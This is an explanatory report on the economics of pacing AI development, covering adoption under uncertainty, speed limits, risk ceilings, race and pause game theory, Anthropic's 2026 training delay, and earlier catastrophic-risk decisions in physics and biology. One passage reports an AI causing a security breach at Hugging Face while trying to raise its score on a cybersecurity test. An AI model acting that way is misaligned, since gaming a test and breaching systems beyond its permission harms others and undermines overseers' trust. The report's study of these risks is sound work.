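The results change if people have to use a technology to find out what is wrong with it. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, as Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). Gans drops that assumption for AI in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

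Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 20, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 60 percent, the first period has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2. A government that could learn nothing from a trial would refuse the technology. But if one period of use shows whether the technology is harmful, and the government can withdraw it if it is, there is a 40 percent chance that people can safely keep it for the second period. That chance adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6, so the trial is worth 1.6. The next table gives the best share of the economy in which to start adoption.

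| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 52% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prospect of learning more favours adopting a technology faster if people can withdraw it later. If they can't, that prospect makes an optimistic government more careful and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. At a 52 percent chance of harm, a government that would otherwise refuse the technology should start by adopting it in almost half of the economy, even though it could never withdraw it there.

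*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* (Economic Policy) lists misinformation, disruption to education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess until people use the technology. Laboratory tests can also miss how people will adapt. Gans suggests that students might cheat with a chatbot in its first year and learn more from it later. An early test could therefore make a useful product look bad.

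The argument is good for harms like these, which start small and leave somebody able to respond, but it is much weaker for extinction. In Gans's model, people discover the harm and then withdraw the technology, but nobody would be left to withdraw a technology that had killed everyone. People would learn about such a danger through use only if smaller accidents warned them first. Gans focuses mainly on harms like those of earlier information technology and mentions catastrophic risks only briefly.

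### A speed limit that follows the evidence

People learn about most technologies both by scaling them up and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that learns in both ways and cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because others bear much of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gain.

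One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and changes as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a tenth of hospitals to use a new diagnostic system in the first year. It might raise the limit to a third in the second year if no problems appeared, and otherwise keep it at a tenth. The regulator finds the right cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled the rollout, using only the information it has.

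Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives society a better result in the worst case than a speed limit, whatever extra information the company has and however strong its taste for risk. The limit stops the company from going any faster, and society can trust a decision to go slower, because a company that cares less about harm than society does would hold back only for a good reason, such as seeing a warning sign or expecting to learn something important soon. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, so a company gains nothing by ignoring it in the hope that officials will give in.

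The worst case here covers what the company knows and wants, but not how dangerous the technology is. A speed limit is therefore a good way to deal with a reckless company, but to set it, the regulator still needs a value for each outcome and an estimate of the danger, such as whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 10 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think the 2023 calls to pause training of more powerful AI now look premature, since later systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. Their model would also support going slowly for another reason, to give researchers and governments time to make a dangerous technology safer.

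### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines how much safety extra time can provide. It studies a plan to keep the risk of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, below a ceiling in every month, while delaying no stage of AI development by more than 12 months. The delay is limited because a rival might catch up if it were longer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes both the ceiling and the deadline from proposals by the AI Futures Project, which suggested a ceiling of 1 percent a month for each leading company.

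The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later model:

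monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory must halve the danger almost six times. Under Gan's central assumption about how productive safety research is, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory works on nothing else, for a minimum of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

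Gan's main policy puts all computing power into safety research for the first year. The laboratory then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it for this work, instead of half, and uses the rest for safety. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Customers would feel the loss more than the 13 percent suggests, because they would get no services for the first 30 months.

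The monthly ceiling, which Gan sets at about 4.9 percent for three companies together, is much less protective than it sounds. A laboratory that stayed at that level for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The total risk is only 8 percent because extensive early safety research keeps the monthly risk far below the ceiling for most of the period.

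Slowing down without learning can increase the danger, because people spend longer living with risky models. Gan tests a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. The best time to pause also depends on what researchers can learn. In Gan's main scenario, it is at the start. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge later became useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be about nine months in. Starting then would leave a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so the date matters much less than whether the pause produces useful research.

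The inputs to this scenario are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year that a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. It also supplied the estimate that a safety regime could cut the risk to 40 percent, which Gan uses to work out how productive safety research is. Others expect much less danger, including the AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that outsiders can measure the monthly risk, which nobody can do reliably today. The 8 percent is what would follow if these judgements were right, not a forecast.

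Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Better evidence on this would make caution safer and reduce the services customers lose to it. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as in Gan's central assumption, the laboratory could keep both promises with about seven and a half months of safety work at the start. The risk would again be 8 percent, but customers would lose only about 4 percent of five years of services.

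## Can choices be kept reversible when rivals are racing?

A regulator who plans to wait for evidence before acting faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British royal commission on cars that worried most about the dust cars threw up from unsealed roads. People had built their cities around cars before they understood what cars did to cities and the air.

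Collingridge advised people to prefer options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. That advice is hard to follow in a race, because a company that keeps its own choices reversible cannot make its rivals do the same. Rivals may still be able to stop together if each would rather stop than go on alone and can see that the others have stopped.

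### What makes a step hard to undo

The cost of a mistake depends on how long it lasts and what it takes to put right:

cost of a mistake = harm per month × months until people correct it + cost of correcting it

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic AI makes errors that do harm worth 2 a month, and doctors take three months to notice. If the hospital has kept its radiologists, it can withdraw the system in one more month at a cost of 5, for a total loss of 2 × 4 + 5 = 13. If it let them go years ago, it may have to spend two years and 100 rebuilding the department before it can withdraw the system, for a total loss of 2 × 27 + 100 = 154. Keeping the decision reversible therefore saves 141 if the mistake happens. If the extra radiologists cost 60, keeping them would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake were above 60 / 141, or about 43 percent.

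A staged release to a few users is one of the easiest AI decisions to undo. The company runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access within hours, although rivals keep what they have learned from it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is much harder to undo because nobody can recall the copies. Stolen weights can't be recalled either. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a laboratory with secure weights can delay releasing a model that turns out to have military uses. The delay does not keep the model from a foreign government that has already stolen the weights.

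People can in principle reverse their economic dependence on AI, but doing so gets harder every year, and the harm may be difficult to notice. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers gives the examples of a résumé that an AI ranks 47th instead of 12th and a loan that it prices slightly too high. Nobody sues over one such decision, and after millions of them people accept the results as normal. Loss of control is the extreme case, because people could no longer correct the AI at all.

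A company can also take a series of steps that are each reversible and still end up in a position it cannot reverse. It can withdraw a model in an afternoon, but by then its rivals may be training a better one in response.

### How a race destroys the value of waiting

In a race, a company that waits may lose its opportunity and still face the danger, because a rival can cause the same catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a simplified example, whoever deploys first wins 100 if all goes well and the other gets nothing, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000.

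deploying first: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340

letting the rival deploy: 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −400

Both results are terrible, but deploying first is better by 60. The expected loss of 400 appears in both lines and cancels out, so the difference would still be 60 if the catastrophe meant a loss of a million. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which rivals deploy even though deployment has a negative value for them. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments then have a negative value while the reason to go first stays as strong as before.

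Tan's first proposed remedy is to share the prize. If winner and loser each received 50 in the example, both lines would come to −370, and neither side would gain by going first. The second is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both sides. Tan concedes that no court could collect after human extinction, but a developer who fears smaller disasters from the same kind of failure might still be more careful.

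The loss cancels out only if the danger is the same no matter who deploys or when. Suppose a company's restraint leads its rival to spend more time on safety, which lowers the risk to 30 percent. Letting the rival deploy is then worth −300, which is better than −340, and a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for restraint. Tan's result is convincing for a company that can do nothing to make its rival safer, but much less so if a slower race would give both sides time for safety research.

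Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training. An AI had caused the breach while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development. But the race continued. A few months later, the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

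### What happens as more companies join

A race can have this effect even if it isn't a winner-takes-all contest between two sides. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

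When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

The same critical number determines whether giving companies more resources is dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, they can also make it safer, because the companies spend some of the resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few companies. Mergers would reduce the pressure to race but would also concentrate control of AI, one of the dangers that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

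Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that if one company commits to going more slowly and safely, its rivals should slow down too, but only if they believe the promise. A company that can drop its promise whenever it likes keeps its own choice reversible but gives its rivals little reason to slow down. In a race, a restraint may therefore be worth more if it is hard to undo.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

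Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. If they are right, an agreement to stop would need outside enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it. Whether they are right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a company, losing it is worth −100 and a catastrophe is worth −900. If both companies build AGI, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one company's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

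| Who builds AGI | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| This company only | 50 | −100 |
| Both | −45 | −180 |
| The rival only | −140 | −260 |

At a 5 percent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whether the rival holds back (50 against 0) or builds (−45 against −140). At 20 percent, a company should hold back if its rival does, because building alone is worth −100, but it should still build if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

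The change happens when building alone stops being worthwhile:

chance of catastrophe > value of winning / (value of winning + harm of catastrophe)

The figures in the table give a threshold of 100/1,000, or 10 percent. The threshold would be 1 percent if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if it were equally bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, even though many arguments for racing are about what a rival would do after winning.

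Research on the rivalry between the United States and China supports a similar conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons and pre-emptive strikes to the model worsens the rivalry, but adding existential risks could make cooperation possible.

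This helps an agreement, but only if both sides believe that the risk is above the threshold. The median AI researcher's estimate was 5 percent. A company leader who accepts that figure, and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, would still want to build alone. A leader who hopes that AI will greatly extend his own life might too, since that raises the value of winning. Even at a 20 percent risk, a company with the same nine-to-one payoffs should hold back only if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

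### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what such a pause would require.

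In their model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and it depends only on how far the leader has got. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever. A company wants to continue, even if its rival is about to stop, as long as:

percentage rise in profit from another month > chance of disaster in that month

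If another month would raise profits by 5 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If profits would rise by only 1 percent, the company would prefer to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would face the same danger and also fall behind.

When each company sees at once what the other does, both stop no later than the point where the two sides of the formula are equal, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will notice and prefer to stop too. If the companies learn of each other's actions slowly enough, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If they learn fairly quickly, they do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they go past the safe point by an amount that grows with the delay.

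Trust also matters, because each company may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, two companies that would both rather stop are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a company that expects to learn quickly what its rival does is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Monitoring has to be fast enough to overcome this temptation.

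The companies could stop at a point that suits them but is far too late for everyone else, because they lose only their profits in a disaster. The stops in the model are also permanent, whereas a real company can start again. A real pause is therefore easier to try but less reassuring to rivals.

### Preparing to act before deciding to act

Winter and Bullock propose that governments escape Collingridge's dilemma by avoiding strict rules for AI now while building the ability to write good ones quickly. AI companies would have to report safety information, and the law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers. Governments would hire more experts, test advanced models and help laboratories protect their model weights. These preparations take years, so a government that waits for an obvious danger before starting will probably be too late.

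Winter and Bullock think that requiring companies to report to the government would slow innovation very little. A reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want regulators to be able to update key definitions. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, but the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. If regulators had set the definition, they could have changed it much faster than legislators could have passed another bill.

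They apply the same reasoning to decisions not to regulate. In 2025, a proposal before the US Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so the ban would have been hard to reverse, and Congress might not have replaced the state laws with federal ones. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

The "radical" part of the plan is that governments should spend almost without limit on it. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5 percent chance of doing some good would justify the cost a thousand times over. That is true only if the benefit would be large. At the value of a life used in the United States, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth more than $3 trillion to that country, so a 5 percent chance of doing so is worth at least $150 billion. If the reduction were a ten-thousandth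 as large, the same chance would be worth about $15 million, and a billion-dollar programme would be a waste.

Somebody must eventually decide when to act, which is a harder problem. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, says he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when regulation has become essential. Experts still disagreed about AI after the four-month forecasting tournament, so officials may disagree even with better information. *Radical Optionality* offers one partial answer, an "if-then" commitment, which is a rule that takes effect when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous abilities. Officials would then settle the hardest argument in advance, when less money depends on it, though they could still choose the wrong test.

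The plan also needs time that a race may not leave. It makes sense if transformative AI is about ten years away. But if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, governments would still be hiring when they had to decide. The plan would be worth starting even then, but it would not be a substitute for slowing the race.

### Six weeks or three days

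On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

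Anthropic has postponed a training run but has not stopped its research. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this modeled figure is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect of companies waiting with every new model as AI approaches superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later superintelligence itself would arrive.

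| What the wait postpones | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures provides nearly that much time.

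But two to three days is a poor measure of what the six weeks could achieve. The delay could make the weights harder to steal, which would preserve Anthropic's ability to withhold the model. In Gan's model, the value of a pause depended mainly on what safety researchers did with it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

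Critics disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

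Other critics object to letting a competitor set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports Adler's argument. Rivals can read about a delayed training run, but they cannot easily check how much research continues during the delay. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could make a future slowdown easier to believe if other companies admitted them too.

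### Who will hold the option?

Keeping a choice open helps only if the people who later make it choose well. A common argument for preventing extinction is that extinction would take away later generations' chance to decide whether the future is worth continuing. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the worst futures are those in which people have lost control or cruel rulers have gained it, and nobody in charge would be willing and able to stop.

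Suppose the future has a 10 percent chance of going so badly that its value is −1,000, and people could avoid that loss by stopping in time. If whoever was in charge had a 90 percent chance of stopping in time, the option to stop would be worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90. But if things went badly because of who was in charge, the chance of stopping might be 2 percent, and the option would be worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2.

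Keeping options open may still be useful despite this objection. As one reader replied, the objection concerns a single argument about extinction, and it is much weaker against keeping an ordinary AI product easy to withdraw. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, thinks option value still matters but that people often exaggerate it.

Keeping an option open can also do harm. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and locks it away can release it later, when people know how to use it safely. But its next chief executive, a government that seizes the company, or a thief could release it before then. If the model's benefits are modest and its future owners are hard to trust, it may be safer never to train it.

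Winter and Bullock take a similar view of government power. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government that could quickly shut down a dangerous AI could use the same power to punish a company that had displeased it. They prefer measures such as testing models, which protect citizens without making them easier to threaten, and suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. These limits reduce the danger of abuse, but they might leave a government with the experts to see that an AI was about to escape human control and no legal power to stop it in time.

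## How were earlier gambles of this kind decided?

Before AI, scientists had to decide whether to stop other work that might cause a global catastrophe. Small groups of experts made most of these decisions, and they rarely agreed in advance on how much risk was acceptable. No catastrophe followed, but that is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. These cases were also easier than AI, because there was less to gain, fewer people were able to do the work, or the feared disaster turned out to be physically impossible.

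### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the bomb's design, travelled to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports Compton's recollection that the two men wanted experiments to confirm that it could not happen. Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

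Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case for safety a year later, in a secret report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared two rates:

safety factor = rate at which hot air loses energy / rate at which fusion supplies it

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the ratio of energy lost to energy gained by a nuclear reaction in the air. If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where data were lacking, the paper assumes the worst, for example that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could have made the air hot enough to cause concern. The paper still mentions a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls for further work because the argument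 was complex and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion and found that it happens less readily than the report had assumed. These measurements are much better evidence than the atmosphere's survival that the bomb was safe in this respect.

The best-known part of the story is probably the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe called this nonsense and said that ignition was impossible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

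In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected the story. But Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced the number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

If Compton did use this limit, he accepted an expected loss of about 7,000 lives (three in a million times a world population of 2.3 billion), not counting future generations. That is far fewer than the tens of millions who died in the war. But the physicists seem to have gone ahead simply because they could find no plausible way for the disaster to happen. They also decided in secret, and few outsiders knew of the question before Buck's article.

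Compton had already avoided asking outsiders in 1942, when he approved the first artificial nuclear reactor, under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, without telling the university's president. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes his explanation that the president, thinking of the university's welfare, would have had to say no. Compton was right about the physics, but he should not have avoided asking just because he expected a refusal.

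### The pause on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, so an accident might have spread genes for antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974, eleven scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in which they asked colleagues around the world to stop giving bacteria new resistance or toxin genes and to stop linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that the danger was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

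Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed to replace the pause with containment that matched the estimated risk. The table gives examples from the summary by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
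| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | More antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers, treated waste |

Scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. They expected to start with strict standards and change them as they learned more.

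The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American recombinant DNA research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar plan in 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how officials soon loosened them. By 1978 they had found the first version unnecessarily restrictive. In 1980 they lowered the requirements for many experiments with a weak laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80 percent of studies, and in 1981 they exempted research with that strain. When two scientists proposed making the rules voluntary, the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

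Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause research, restart it under strict rules and relax the rules later. This counts somewhat against Bostrom's worry that a short moratorium may become a permanent ban. The dangers turned out to be minimal, so Asilomar does not show that the pause prevented a disaster. The pause was not necessarily a mistake, though, because nobody knew in 1974 how small the dangers were.

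The conditions were also unusually favourable. The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke the rules, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique. Europe had its own advisory committee, so the Americans were not holding back alone. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* tells the history of that committee.

### What if the safety calculation is wrong?

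Particle colliders raised the question of extinction again in the late 1990s. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

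Two teams of physicists reassured the public with evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. One team calculated from the survival of the stars that the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years was less than 1 in 50 million. The other used the survival of the Moon and got limits ranging from about 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions.

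Kent objected that even these small numbers were not reassuring. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. These are upper limits, so the real risk could have been far smaller or zero. The second team had first said that even a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it withdrew that claim and relied on theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get a new approval.

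Kent argued that people should agree on an acceptable risk long before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should take part. He calculated that the limit would have to be about one in a quadrillion a year to match existing rules on radiation, even without counting future generations. Calculations about unfamiliar physics cannot easily show that a risk is that low.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is:

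(chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the risk is 1 percent. The total is then:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so checking the original arithmetic to more decimal places would make no difference.

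A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. One of the RHIC analyses had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

The 1 percent risk of disaster after a flaw is much harder to defend. A flawed proof of safety does not make an experiment dangerous, and a strangelet disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true together. If the risk after a flaw were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that one calculation can't establish an extremely low risk, but it doesn't show what the risk is. Ord and colleagues agree that hardly anyone knows what number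 to use.

Independent arguments can help people judge such a gamble. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, gave three reasons not to fear that the collider would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Several theories imply that such a black hole would vanish at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays and survived. A lasting black hole without a charge would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

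If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a billion cases. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance of all three failing is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. Even if the physics implies a number that small, nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues thought the stakes called for more analysis, including by people outside physics. CERN went ahead without it, as they had expected.

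### Only survivors can write the history

The safety case for RHIC contained a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified in 2005, five years after the collider started running. The safety case treated the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. But anyone who asks how rare they are must live on a planet that has survived, however few planets do.

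If 1,000 civilisations each take four gambles with extinction, and each gamble carries a 20 percent risk, about 410 civilisations will survive all four. At a 0.1 percent risk, about 996 will. In both cases, the survivors' historians will find four gambles and no extinctions, and may praise their ancestors' wisdom. Survival may still be some evidence that the risk was low, since more civilisations survive when it is, but philosophers disagree about how much. An airline's safety record is certainly a different kind of evidence, because people who weren't on board survive to count the crashes.

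Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the Earth's age. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests such disasters are rare. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year. That figure also depends on their argument being right.

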